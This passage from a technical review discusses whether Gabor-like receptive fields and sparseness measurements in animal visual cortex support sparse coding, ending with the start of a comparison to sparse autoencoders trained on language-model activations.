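The reduction is less exact for a network, because each unit in sparse coding learns from the part of the patch that the other units have not explained, instead of from the whole patch. In their simulations, Brito and Gerstner let each unit learn from the whole patch and relied on inhibition between units to keep the filters different. They acknowledge that this simplification has no theoretical justification, but report that it made no qualitative difference to the filters.

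### Half of all functions will do

In whitened images, every direction has the same variance, so directions differ only in the shape of their distributions. A small oriented filter gives an output near zero for most patches, because most have no matching edge in that place, and a large output for a few. A filter with random weights adds up many unrelated pixels and its outputs are closer to Gaussian. Whether a rule finds edges should therefore depend on whether $F$ is larger on average for a heavy-tailed variable than for a Gaussian one. Brito and Gerstner's selectivity index measures this:

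$$SI=\frac{\langle F(l)\rangle-\langle F(g)\rangle}{\sigma_F}.$$

Here $l$ is a Laplacian variable and $g$ is now a Gaussian variable, both with variance 1. $\sigma_F$ is the geometric mean of the root-mean-square values of $F(l)$ and $F(g)$. It ensures that multiplying $f$ by a positive constant does not change the index.

For $f(u)=u^3$, the average of $F=u^4/4$ is a quarter of the fourth moment. The fourth moment is 6 for the Laplacian and 3 for the Gaussian, so the averages are 1.5 and 0.75. Dividing their difference, 0.75, by $\sigma_F$, which is about 5.67, gives an index of about 0.13. The index is positive, so this rule should find edges. For $f(u)=-u^3$ the index is $-0.13$, and the rule should find the direction with the lightest tails. For any function with a nonzero index, either $f$ or $-f$ should find edges, so about half of all functions are suitable.

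Some suitable functions, such as $f(u)=-\sin u$, look nothing like a neuron's response. Here $F$ is $\cos u-1$. The average of $\cos u$ is higher for the Laplacian (0.667) than for the Gaussian (0.607), so this rule should find edges too. Bell and Sejnowski's rule favours outputs with a small average size, because its $F$ is close to $-|u|$ for large $u$, apart from a constant. It does so even though it weakens synapses when the match is good, which seems backwards. At equal variance, the average size is 0.71 for the Laplacian and 0.80 for the Gaussian, because the Laplacian has more values near zero.

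Brito and Gerstner tested ten functions on a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs. They whitened the patches completely and ran each function four times from random weights.

| Function | Origin | Filters learned |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic rectifier | Synaptic plasticity | Localized and oriented |
| Linear rectifier | Sparse coding, absolute-value penalty | Localized and oriented |
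| Cauchy function | Sparse coding, logarithmic penalty | Localized and oriented |
| Hard threshold | Sparse coding, fixed cost per active unit | Localized and oriented |
| Negative sigmoid | ICA, entropy version | Localized and oriented |
| u³ | ICA, kurtosis version | Localized and oriented |
| −sin u | Mathematical test case | Localized and oriented |
| u | Linear Hebbian learning | Not oriented |
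| Symmetric, piecewise linear | Mathematical test case | Localized, not oriented |
| −cos u | Mathematical test case | Localized, not oriented |

When they flipped the sign of the first seven functions, the network learned random-looking patterns instead.

The linear function fails because its $F$ is $u^2/2$, whose average is half the variance and thus the same in every direction. Symmetric functions, for which $f(u)=f(-u)$, fail because their $F$ takes opposite values for $u$ and $-u$, so its average is zero if every image is as common as its photographic negative. Natural images are not quite this symmetric, and the asymmetry is enough to make the filters localized but not oriented.

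A function can also have the right general form but the wrong settings. If weakening in the quadratic rectifier starts at an input of 1 (in units where the input has variance 1), strengthening must start below 3.5, or the neuron learns a random pattern. The Cauchy function's index is positive for any $\lambda$ above zero, but small.

These results help with two questions left over from the 1996 experiments. Olshausen and Millman found that assuming a two-peaked distribution of coefficients did not give Gabor-like filters. This fits the theory, because that assumption discourages values near zero and so probably falls in the unsuitable half. The filters therefore depend on the penalty, but mostly on which half it falls in. Brito and Gerstner add that the features a sparse-coding model learns generally don't have the distribution the model assumed, so the model cannot be learning them because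 they match that assumption.

Sparsity can mean that a neuron's responses have heavy tails over many images, or that few neurons in a population are active at once. Brito and Gerstner's single neuron learned an edge filter with no other neurons to compete with and no limit on how often it fired. Learning such filters therefore requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor a mostly silent population, though competition matters for getting a variety of them.

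### Clustering

*An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared four methods on patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two were networks with a sparsity penalty. One was a sparse autoencoder, of an older kind than those now used on language models, and the other was a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic network with binary hidden units. The remaining two were clustering methods, k-means and Gaussian mixtures.

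K-means assigns each patch to the nearest of $K$ points, called centroids, moves each centroid to the average of its patches, and repeats. It has no sparsity penalty, but it describes each patch by a single centroid, which is the sparsest possible code. On whitened patches, the centroids were sharply localized and looked very similar to the filters from the other methods. Without whitening, they did not look like those filters, because correlations between pixels dominated the distances.

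*K-Means Recovers ICA Filters When Independent Components Are Sparse* attributes the similarity between k-means and ICA filters to a close mathematical connection between the two methods. Informally, if a patch usually has only one strong component, whitened patches far from the origin lie along spikes, one for each direction and sign. Centroids placed on these spikes are close to many patches and point along the independent components.

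Coates and colleagues also measured how useful the filters were by training a linear classifier on their outputs. With 1,600 filters, the classifier correctly labeled 77.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images using a version of k-means, compared with 73.4% using the sparse autoencoder and 72.4% using the sparse Boltzmann machine. In this version of k-means, a centroid's output is how much closer it is to the patch than the centroids are on average, or zero if it is farther than average, so roughly half of the outputs are active. With the strict version, where only the nearest centroid is active, accuracy fell to 68.6%.

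The 9.3-point drop came from changing how responses were computed, not how filters were learned, and the much less sparse code did better. Reading patches at every second pixel position instead of every position also lowered the score by at least 3 points. On NORB, another image collection, all the methods scored between 96.2% and 97.0% with the same settings. Good task performance is therefore also a poor guide to which objective produced a set of filters.

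### Noise in place of a penalty

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Olshausen and colleagues (2023) trained networks without a sparsity penalty. Each network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and learned to reconstruct whole, clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with added Gaussian noise. Networks trained with noise became sparsely active, while those trained without it stayed densely active. More noise made the activity sparser, up to a point. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more, units began to form Gabor-like filters and round centre-surround ones that resembled receptive fields in the retina.

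The reason lies in how a ReLU unit passes on noise. When a unit's input is exactly at the threshold of zero, noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.40 to the output on average. When the input is 3 below the threshold, the same noise adds only 0.0004. A unit should therefore stay well below the threshold when it has nothing to contribute, and rise far above it when it does, so that noise cannot switch it off. A filter can do both only if its output is usually small and occasionally very large. Bricken and colleagues note that Gabor filters have such high-kurtosis outputs on natural images, which makes it easy to separate signal from noise with a threshold.

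Training with noise thus seems to favour heavy tails even when the objective has no explicit term rewarding them, but the activation function matters. ReLU and two similar one-sided functions generally led to sparse activity, while the symmetric sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent did not.

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained networks with an L1 penalty and weights of fixed length. These networks learned Gabor filters and textures but no centre-surround filters, and most of their units were inactive for every image. The two kinds of training can therefore be told apart by more than the presence of Gabor filters. Bricken and colleagues suggest that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding in the brain, with saving energy as an added benefit. They compared their filters with biological ones only by eye, so the evidence for this theory is, if anything, weaker than the 1996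 evidence for sparse coding.

### Heavy tails without edges

Baddeley objected in 1996 that the heavy tails all these methods look for need not come from edges or any other interesting structure. Contrast varies across a photograph. It is low in a patch of sky and high in a patch of foliage, so a filter that ignores overall brightness gives small outputs in the sky and large ones in the foliage. The outputs from the whole photograph then have heavy tails, even if those within each region are Gaussian.

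Suppose that a filter's output is Gaussian with variance 1 in half of the patches and variance 9 in the other half. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so

$$\langle u^2\rangle=\frac{1+9}{2}=5,\qquad \langle u^4\rangle=\frac{3\cdot1^2+3\cdot9^2}{2}=123,\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{123}{5^2}=4.92.$$

Even patches of pure noise, with no edges, can produce a kurtosis well above 3 if their variance differs from patch to patch. If the variance is 25 in a tenth of the patches and 1 in the rest, the kurtosis is about 16.5, which is higher than the 13.0 that Bell and Sejnowski measured for independent components on photographs. Baddeley found that variable contrast alone predicts the output distributions of filters on natural images well, if the filters ignore overall brightness.

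He also argued that maximizing kurtosis gives filters unlike real cells. The round centre-surround filter with the highest kurtosis would be as small as possible, with a centre almost as wide as its surround. Oriented filters would always be vertical. Of all the filters he tested, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had the highest kurtosis and the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

Bell and Sejnowski conceded part of this, because very thin edge detectors dominated their own high-kurtosis filters, but they questioned whether such filters conflict with physiology. Small filters are numerous partly because it takes more of them to cover a patch, and the eye does not sample scenes in random 12-by-12-pixel squares.

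The objection convincingly explains the heavy tails but does not fully explain the filters. If contrast varied only from one patch to the next, and the patches were otherwise whitened noise, every filter would have the same heavy-tailed output. The average of $F$ would then be equal in all directions, and the learning rule would have no gradient to follow. Contrast that varies within a patch does favour small filters, because a large filter averages over regions of different contrast. That may be why maximizing kurtosis leads to such tiny filters. It is harder to see why varying contrast would favour a variety of orientations.

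Before whitening, Coates and colleagues subtracted the mean from each patch and divided it by its standard deviation. In the numerical example, that would lower the kurtosis from 4.92 to about 3. All four of their methods still learned localized filters, so learning such filters does not require differences in contrast between patches. Baddeley's argument is still a good reason not to treat high kurtosis by itself as a sign of structure. The gap between 13.0 for the independent components and 6.7 for the principal components on the same photographs is more informative than either figure alone.

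### What "regardless" covers

Brito and Gerstner describe simple-cell filters as developing from natural images "regardless" of the specific function $f$. The experiment behind this claim varied $f$ but kept the same photographs, complete whitening, patch size, and single layer of fixed-length weights. It therefore shows that, given whitened natural images, most details of the objective make little difference. The filters still depend on the data, as Olshausen and Field had already shown with artificial images of pixels and gratings.

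Brito and Gerstner also examined what changes the filters. They trained networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons with three of the functions and fitted Gabor functions to the learned filters. The hard threshold gave somewhat shorter filters than the other two functions. Increasing the number of neurons had a larger effect, because competition forced the neurons into a wider range of positions, orientations and shapes.

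Whitening had a large effect too. Olshausen and Field's 1996 filter assumes that the amplitude of a spatial frequency $f$ in a photograph falls as $1/f$. In their ten photographs the exponent is closer to 1.2, so the filtered images still have more variance at low frequencies. When Brito and Gerstner used this filter instead of complete whitening, networks with few neurons learned broad patterns like principal components with all three functions. Only the network with 1,000 neurons learned more localized filters. A researcher comparing two theories of the cortex could easily mistake a difference in preprocessing or network size for a difference between the theories.

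In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), Saxe, Bhand and colleagues varied both the algorithm and the data. They trained about 60,000 models using five algorithms: sparse coding, ICA, k-means, sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines. All five learned localized, bandpass filters from whitened versions of Olshausen and Field's ten photographs, but none learned the round blobs with a single excitatory region that some real cells have.

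This agreement is less impressive than it appears, because Saxe and colleagues chose sparse-learning algorithms already known to produce Gabor-like filters and tuned each one to fit recordings from animals. Their experiments with other data are stronger evidence. For touch, they asked volunteers wearing gloves to grasp objects dusted with powder, then photographed where the powder stuck. From 1,248 grasps, the algorithms learned filters that each covered part of one finger. The researchers then fused the middle and ring fingers of the gloves and collected 782 more grasps. All five algorithms learned filters that spanned both fingers, much as neurons in monkeys respond to touch on both fingers after surgeons join them.

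The same happened with sight and sound. When some of the training images contained only one orientation, to imitate what kittens raised with special goggles saw, all five algorithms learned too many filters for that orientation. When a pulsed 4-kilohertz tone accompanied natural sounds, they learned too many filters for that frequency. In every setting, changing the data changed the filters, and all five algorithms gave qualitatively similar results.

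Gabor-like receptive fields would therefore be quite likely even if the brain did not use sparse coding, so finding them is only weak evidence that it does. Brito and Gerstner conclude that oriented filters are not enough to distinguish between theories, and that the variety of filter shapes is not much better because it depends strongly on network size and preprocessing.

Graham interprets the convergence more favourably in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*. He argues that the environment itself is sparse, so any system that learns efficiently from natural inputs will become sparse, whether or not sparsity is its objective. He points out that early convolutional networks learned Gabor-like filters while training to classify labelled images. This is a reasonable explanation of why so many methods agree, and it attributes the agreement to the images, as Brito and Gerstner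 do. But Graham also expects learning almost any task on natural inputs to produce sparse representations. Bricken and colleagues' networks are a counterexample, because they learned to reconstruct natural images but stayed densely active until noise was added.

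## What recordings from visual cortex say about sparse coding

Many theories of the visual cortex lead to Gabor-like receptive fields, so a test of sparse coding needs a measurement that would come out differently if the brain had the same kind of cells but did not optimize sparseness. Some researchers have examined the finer details of receptive-field shape, and others have measured how much a code gains from oriented filters. In the most direct tests, researchers record from many neurons at once to measure how sparse their activity is and find what makes it more or less sparse.

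### The variety of shapes

Ringach compared macaque cells with learned filters by reducing each fitted Gabor function to two numbers:

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f.$$

These are the width and length of the Gaussian window, measured in periods of the grating. They describe only a field's shape, because they do not depend on its position, orientation, overall size or phase. In a symmetric field, the grating's first dark stripe is half a period from the centre, where the window has fallen to $e^{-1/(8n_x^2)}$ of its peak height. The stripe is almost invisible at $n_x=0.2$, where this fraction is 0.04, and prominent at $n_x=0.5$, where it is 0.61. A field with small values of both numbers is a round blob.

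The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve that ran from blobs to long fields with several stripes. Ringach plotted two sets of learned filters on the same axes, one from ICA and one from a later version of Olshausen's sparse-coding network. The ICA filters all had nearly the same shape. The sparse-coding filters varied more, but the great majority in both sets had more stripes than the cells. Neither set contained many blobs, although cells with only a weak preference for orientation are common in macaque V1. Ringach still thought it was too early to reject either theory, because the shapes of learned filters also depend on the choice of images, the preprocessing and the algorithm.

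Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, learned the parameters of 256 Gabor functions from photographs and found no blobs either. The learned phases were evenly spread, as several studies had reported in cats, whereas Ringach's macaque cells clustered into symmetric and antisymmetric fields. The match with cats means little, because Loxley started the phases evenly spread and learning hardly changed them.

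Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the mismatch to the penalty. The penalties of 1996 discourage large total activity but allow many units to be slightly active. Rehn and Sommer instead charged a fixed price $\theta$ for every active unit, whatever its strength:

$$E=\tfrac12\Big\|x-\sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2+\theta\cdot(\text{number of nonzero } a_i).$$

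A unit with activity $a$ can lower the first term by at most $a^2/2$, so it is worth using only if $|a|>\sqrt{2\theta}$. At $\theta=0.31$, the value they used for their comparison with macaques, a unit is either silent or has an activity of magnitude at least about 0.79.

Rehn and Sommer trained their network on whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and fitted Gabor functions to 447 of its receptive fields. They did the same for 302 fields from a network with the 1996 penalty, then compared both sets with the fields of 146 macaque cells. The network with the 1996 penalty produced edge detectors but no blobs or fields with many stripes. Rehn and Sommer's network produced all three types, in proportions close to those in the monkeys. Its symmetric and antisymmetric fields also formed separate clusters, though these were tighter than in the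 monkeys. Their explanation is that very few units are active for each patch, so each unit learns from a small set of patches that match it closely.

The improvement is real, but it supports the theory less than it seems to. Rehn and Sommer tried values of $\theta$ across several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields looked most like the macaque data. They chose the setting for the 1996 penalty in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the match is not a prediction because they used the data to choose the setting. Olshausen's tenfold overcomplete dictionaries also contained blobs with an absolute-value penalty, so a fixed penalty per active unit is not the only way to get them. If macaques had no blobs, a smaller dictionary with the older penalty would have fitted the data well.

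SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons that Zylberberg and colleagues introduced in 2011, keeps activity low in a different way. Each neuron adjusts its firing threshold until it fires at a set average rate, and neurons that tend to fire together learn to inhibit one another. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) compared SAILnet's receptive fields with 250 macaque fields from Ringach's laboratory without fitting Gabor functions. For each macaque field, they shifted, rotated and rescaled every SAILnet field and recorded the best match. As a benchmark, they also matched each macaque field against the other 249. SAILnet's fields matched almost as well as the other macaque fields did, though the difference was statistically significant.

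This procedure tests only whether each real field has a counterpart in the model. Because one model field can match many cells, a model could have blobs and edges in the wrong proportions, or fields that no cell has, and still match well. Zylberberg and DeWeese did not apply the procedure to models that learn without a sparseness objective, so the good match is not evidence for sparse coding over those models.

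Many V1 cells have a receptive field in each eye. The offset between the two, called disparity, carries information about depth and can't be tested with single photographs. Hunter and Hibbard (2016), in *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, point out that ICA filters learned from pairs of photographs only have disparities that are whole or half multiples of the stripe period. For example, a filter with stripes eight pixels apart would have an offset of 0, 4 or 8 pixels, but not 3. Recordings from mammals show no such restriction. Hunter and Hibbard then trained an extension of ICA, whose units tolerate shifts in a pattern's position, on 500,000 pairs of patches. These units still detected features only at about the distance on which the eyes are fixated. They did not test sparse coding, but it is similar enough to ICA that it may well have the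 same problem.

### What oriented filters gain

Even a perfect match in shape would not explain why the brain has oriented filters. The usual explanation is that they make the code more efficient by removing redundancy, which is the information that different outputs share. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured how much they remove. For filter outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the redundancy is

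$$I=\sum_i H(y_i)-H(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The second term is hard to estimate when there are dozens of outputs, but it is the same for all the sets of filters that Eichhorn and colleagues compared, because they scaled each set to preserve volume. To compare two sets, they therefore only needed the entropies of the individual outputs.

Their baseline was random whitening, which rotates whitened patches at random, so the filters have no particular orientation or position. They ran random whitening, principal component analysis and ICA on about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from scenes around Bristol.

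| Redundancy removed, in bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, compared with raw pixels | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Principal components, beyond random whitening | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ICA, beyond random whitening | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The oriented ICA filters thus account for only 3.20% of the total reduction in colour images and 2.39% in grey ones, and random filters account for the rest. The oriented filters' share stayed at about 3% for larger patches.

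A defender of the efficiency explanation could object to counting from raw pixels, because the retina already removes some of the correlation between neighbouring points. The cortex therefore starts with less redundancy, and oriented filters there should remove a larger share of it. An earlier study by Lewicki and Olshausen used images filtered in a similar way and found that learned filters were 15 to 20% better than traditional ones. Eichhorn and colleagues consider that figure misleading because the filtering had already removed much of the pairwise correlation. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether the question is about the whole visual system or only the step into V1.

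A second comparison by Eichhorn and colleagues avoids this problem because it starts after whitening. They tested how well two models describe the whitened patches. ICA assumes that its filter outputs are independent, and for colour patches it has to fit more than 10,000 numbers. The other model has two parameters, which describe how overall contrast varies from patch to patch. It treats all whitened patches of the same contrast as equally likely, so the shape of the filters doesn't affect its fit. Compared with random whitening, ICA saved 0.16 bits per component on colour images and 0.09 on grey ones, while the two-parameter model saved 0.28 and 0.29. This result is similar to Baddeley's objection that varying contrast, not edges, produces the heavy tails of filter outputs.

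Eichhorn and colleagues also showed directly that ICA's outputs are not independent. They shuffled each output separately across patches, which makes the outputs independent, and then calculated how randomly oriented filters would respond to the shuffled data. The responses were nearly Gaussian, as expected when many independent quantities are added together. On real patches, the same filters give heavy-tailed, roughly Laplacian responses, so the real ICA outputs must depend on one another, probably because many of them are large at once when contrast is high.

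ICA compressed images less efficiently than principal component analysis, which needed up to one bit less per component for the same reconstruction error. Principal components are perpendicular, but ICA's patterns overlap, so rounding errors in ICA's outputs distort the reconstructed image more.

These results seriously weaken the idea that cells became oriented to remove redundancy, at least if the cells act as linear filters. They do not settle the question for sparse coding, where the dictionary is overcomplete and units compete. Eichhorn and colleagues expect that only a nonlinear model will show a clear advantage for oriented filters.

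Sparse coding might also save energy. Rehn and Sommer estimated how many impulses an observer would need to tell which of 80, 160 or 320 patches a network was encoding. The observer needed almost ten times fewer impulses from their network than from the network with the 1996 penalty. But this compares two sparse codes, so it does not show how much energy a brain would save by using a sparse code at all.

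### Measuring sparseness in the brain

Lifetime sparseness describes how unevenly one neuron's activity is spread over time or over a set of images. Population sparseness describes how unevenly activity is spread over many neurons at one moment. Physiologists often use the same formula for both:

$$S=\frac{1-\Big(\frac1N\sum_i r_i\Big)^2\Big/\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2}{1-\frac1N}.$$

For population sparseness, $r_i$ is the firing rate of neuron $i$ and $N$ is the number of neurons. For lifetime sparseness, $r_i$ is one neuron's response to image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. With four neurons, $S$ is 0 if they all fire at the same rate and 1 if only one fires. For rates of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the mean square is 7, so $S=(1-4/7)/0.75\approx0.57$.

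A code can have one kind of sparseness without the other. If all neurons fire together for one of ten images and are silent for the rest, each neuron has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that image is 0. If a single neuron fires equally for every image while the others stay silent, the population sparseness is always 1 and the active neuron's lifetime sparseness is 0. The proposed benefits also differ. Population sparseness matters for efficiency, because an efficient code needs a small and different set of neurons for each image, whereas lifetime sparseness mainly reflects how selective a neuron is.

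Recordings from V1 generally give high values on both measures of sparseness. These values are weak evidence that the brain optimizes sparseness, because any selective neuron is quiet most of the time. It is also unclear how high a value would have to be to confirm the theory. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore compared sparseness between conditions where the theory seems to predict a change.

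### Young ferrets and anaesthetized rats

If the cortex learns a sparse code from visual experience, its activity should become sparser as the animal grows up. Berkes and colleagues first checked that a model behaves this way. They trained a sparse-coding model with 48 units on photographs and measured its responses to new patches throughout training. Lifetime and population sparseness both rose steadily. So did activity sparseness, a simpler measure defined as the share of neurons whose activity stays below a threshold.

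They then analyzed recordings from 15 ferrets, ranging in age from 29 or 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, in adulthood. Each ferret watched scenes from a film for a total of 25 minutes while 16 electrodes recorded activity in V1. All three measures of sparseness fell with age. The rank correlation with age, which would be −1 if a measure always fell as age increased, was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. The neurons also became more dependent on one another with age (rank correlation 0.73).

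The second test relied on competition between units. Suppose two units have to explain a brightness value of 2 as $x_1+1.3\,x_2$. Infinitely many combinations work, but only two use a single unit: $x_1=2$ with $x_2=0$, or $x_2\approx1.54$ with $x_1=0$. The units must inhibit each other to settle on one of these. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the inhibition in their model, several units responded to the same part of the image and all three measures of sparseness fell.

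The anaesthetic isoflurane, at low doses, disrupts signals within the cortex but leaves the input from the eyes mostly intact. If the cortex uses competition to make its activity sparse, anaesthesia should make it less sparse. Berkes and colleagues recorded from 39 units in three rats that watched a film of a walk in the woods, first awake and then at four depths of anaesthesia. Contrary to the prediction, all three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened.

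The ferret result is stronger than the rat result. The rat experiment involved only three animals and depends on the assumption that isoflurane acts much like weaker inhibition in the model. Isoflurane also lowers firing rates overall, which can raise $S$ by itself. Multiplying all rates by the same factor leaves $S$ unchanged, but subtracting the same amount from each does not. If the rates of 5, 1, 1 and 1 all fall by 1, only one neuron is still active and $S$ rises from 0.57 to 1. Berkes and colleagues regard this sensitivity as appropriate, because the energy a code uses depends on the overall rate. But higher sparseness under anaesthesia could then come from a general loss of excitability, in which case it would be little evidence about competition in the awake brain.

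### When sparse coding becomes less sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that a network can learn a sparse code while its activity becomes less sparse. They ran SAILnet twice with the same images, learning rates and target firing rate, and changed only the starting values. Activity became sparser during learning when the network started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, but less sparse, as in the ferrets, when it started with high thresholds and strong inhibition. Both runs ended with similar sparseness and with oriented, localized receptive fields that matched the macaque data equally well.

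They got the same pair of outcomes from Olshausen and Field's own published code by changing only the size of the random values in the initial dictionary. The reason is easiest to see with one element of length $s$, an absolute-value penalty, and a patch that has the same shape as the element and strength $c$. The cost is $(c-sa)^2+\lambda a$, and the best coefficient is

$$a=\frac{1}{s}\Big(c-\frac{\lambda}{2s}\Big)$$

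if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The element therefore stays inactive unless the patch is stronger than $\lambda/(2s)$. At $\lambda=1$, this threshold is 1 for an element of length 0.5 but only 0.25 for an element of length 2. A dictionary of short elements gives very sparse activity, which becomes less sparse as the algorithm gradually lengthens the elements.

The reply shows that the ferret data do not rule out sparse coding, which is all Zylberberg and DeWeese claim. It also makes the theory harder to test. If activity can become more or less sparse depending on the starting point, and nobody knows the starting point in a newborn ferret, then a change in either direction is weak evidence. The final level of sparseness does not help either, because the modeller sets it, through the target firing rate in SAILnet and the weight of the penalty in Olshausen and Field's algorithm.

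Looking at what changes along with sparseness could still provide a test. In the SAILnet run that resembled the ferrets, sparseness fell because the neurons lowered their initially high thresholds and the inhibition between them changed. If the same happens in real animals, V1 neurons should be harder to excite just after the eyes open than in adulthood.

The growing dependence between the ferrets' neurons is a more serious difficulty. SAILnet's inhibitory connections make its neurons less correlated, and efficient-coding theories in general propose that neural codes reduce redundancy. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that this finding conflicts with such theories, and that the difference between waking and anaesthesia may be another problem. Different starting values might also explain the growing dependence, but their paper did not show this. Berkes and colleagues suggest that V1 combines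 evidence from the eyes with expectations from higher areas, which would make neurons more dependent as the animal learns about the world. Zylberberg and DeWeese point out that models of this kind have not yet reproduced the receptive fields of simple cells, whereas sparse coding has.

More recent recordings from mice suggest the opposite. Homann, Kim and colleagues, in *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, showed four awake adult mice the same four images in a loop for about an hour a day on six days. They used fluorescence microscopy to track the activity of about 50 cells per mouse. Over time, population sparseness increased and correlations between the cells decreased. The most active cells responded about as strongly as before, while the many weakly active ones responded less. On average, the most active tenth of the cells were about 40 times as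 active as the least active half at first, and about 55 times as active by the end.

This looks like the increase that Berkes and colleagues had expected to see in ferrets. But if an unknown starting point means that a decrease in sparseness can't refute sparse coding, it also means that an increase can't confirm it. The experiment also tested something narrower than learning to see, since the mice were adults with mature receptive fields and saw four artificial images about 3,600 times a day. A cortex that responds less to familiar things could produce a similar result. Homann and colleagues note that the increase can't go on for long, because at the measured rate population sparseness would pass its maximum of 1 by day 25. They also describe other studies of repeated exposure with conflicting results, including one in which responses grew stronger.

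### Competition between neurons

Testing for competition between units is more promising, because competition distinguishes a sparse-coding unit from a plain filter. Adding something to the image, even outside a sparse-coding unit's receptive field, can silence that unit if other units then represent the image better.

Vinje and Gallant reported in 2000 that V1 activity is sparser when the stimulus extends beyond a cell's receptive field, a result that Homann and colleagues cite as an early sign of sparse activity. According to Zylberberg and DeWeese, stimulating a larger part of the visual field also makes responses less correlated, and researchers have suggested that inhibition between neurons is the cause. The finding fits sparse coding well and is hard to explain if cells are independent filters. Unlike the ferret and mouse results, it does not depend on how a network started out, because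 it compares responses to two stimuli in the same adult brain.

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, worked out how competition affects a single unit's responses. If a unit applies a function to a weighted sum of the pixels, as linear, threshold and sigmoid units do, any change to the image that is perpendicular to its weights leaves the response exactly the same. In sparse coding, where units compete, such a change can alter the response.

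The two dictionary elements from the 1996 algorithm, which both have length one and overlap by 0.8, illustrate this. If the image is identical to element 1, its match with element 1 is 1. Adding the right pattern perpendicular to element 1 turns the image into 1.25 times element 2. The match with element 1 is still $1.25\times0.8=1$, so an ordinary filter's response would not change. In sparse coding, however, unit 2 now represents the whole image and unit 1 falls silent.

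Paiton and colleagues trained three networks with 768 units each on a million patches of natural images. One was a linear autoencoder, one a sparse autoencoder with sigmoid units, and one a sparse-coding network in which units inhibit each other. All three learned Gabor-like filters, but the sparse-coding units were more sharply tuned to the orientation of gratings than the units in the other two. They also compared sparse-coding units with linear units that had identical weights, using 100,000 patches of natural images. Fewer patches drove a sparse-coding unit to at least half its maximum response, and those patches resembled its weights more closely. Two systems with the same filters can therefore respond to images quite differently, and comparing only their receptive fields would miss this.

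Paiton and colleagues cite earlier measurements in macaques rather than recording from neurons themselves. In those measurements, orientation selectivity ranges from very weak to very sharp, and they argue that at least some of the cells are more selective than a single layer of ordinary filters could be. That is plausible, but V1 is not a single layer of filters, and they acknowledge that several layers of ordinary units can also produce responses that fall when the image changes in a perpendicular direction. Sharp tuning is therefore stronger evidence against a single-layer model than against models with several layers.

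### Which predictions belong to sparse coding

Rearing experiments show that receptive fields adapt to what a young animal sees, which sparse coding and related theories all assume. Berkes and colleagues cite a study of kittens that wore goggles, in which a sparse coding model predicted how the unusual visual input would change the receptive fields. Predicting such changes isn't specific to sparse coding, because k-means, ICA and the other algorithms that Saxe and colleagues tried predict them too.

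Sparse coding, unlike theories that treat each neuron as a separate filter, predicts how strongly one neuron should suppress another. Its units inhibit one another in proportion to the overlap between their dictionary elements, so an experimenter who had mapped two neurons' receptive fields could predict the suppression between them and check it without knowing how the animal developed.

Inhibition that follows the overlap between receptive fields would be good evidence that neurons in V1 compete to represent an image, but it would not show whether sparseness is the reason they do. Rehn and Sommer's network uses the same overlaps as the 1996 algorithm, but the algorithm subtracts inhibition from a unit's input, whereas their network applies it by multiplication and can switch a unit off altogether. They think that deciding between the two will require models closer to real neurons. SAILnet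 sets its inhibition by learning which neurons tend to fire together, and reducing correlations could be an objective of the brain even if sparseness is not.

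## Does the lesson carry over from images to network activations?

An SAE can reveal more about a network than the 1996 algorithm could about the brain, because it learns from the network's activations instead of from photographs. For a text $x$ and network weights $W$, the activation vector is $h=F_W(x)$, so the SAE's training data depend on the texts as well as the weights.

### What activations add

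If a layer has lost information about the text, an SAE can't recover it from that layer's activations. A latent that reliably fires on legal language therefore shows that the layer still carries information about legal language. By contrast, a dictionary learned from photographs doesn't show which information reaches the cortex.

A latent also has a direction in the network's activation space. Researchers can add that direction to the activations, or remove it, and see how the output changes. A 1996 dictionary element is a pattern of pixels, which an experimenter can show to an animal but can't insert into its cortex.

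Information can be present in a layer without any later layer using it. If adding a latent's direction to the activations changes the output, that is better evidence of use, but it doesn't prove that the network uses that exact direction. For example, if the latent's direction and the one the network uses both have length one and their dot product is 0.8, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.8 units along the second, which could be what changes the output.

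### A random layer can preserve a sparse code

Two experiments on photographs show that an untrained layer can preserve much of the structure in its input. In *Adaptive compressed sensing*, Coulter, Hillar and colleagues (2009) multiplied whitened patches of 12 by 12 pixels by a fixed random matrix, which mixed the 144 pixel values into 60 numbers. They trained a sparse-coding network with 432 units on these numbers alone. The units' input weights looked noisy, but when the researchers averaged the original patches, weighted by each unit's response, they found smooth receptive fields like those from ordinary sparse coding. They then sent the code through a second random matrix, trained another network on the output, and got similar receptive fields.

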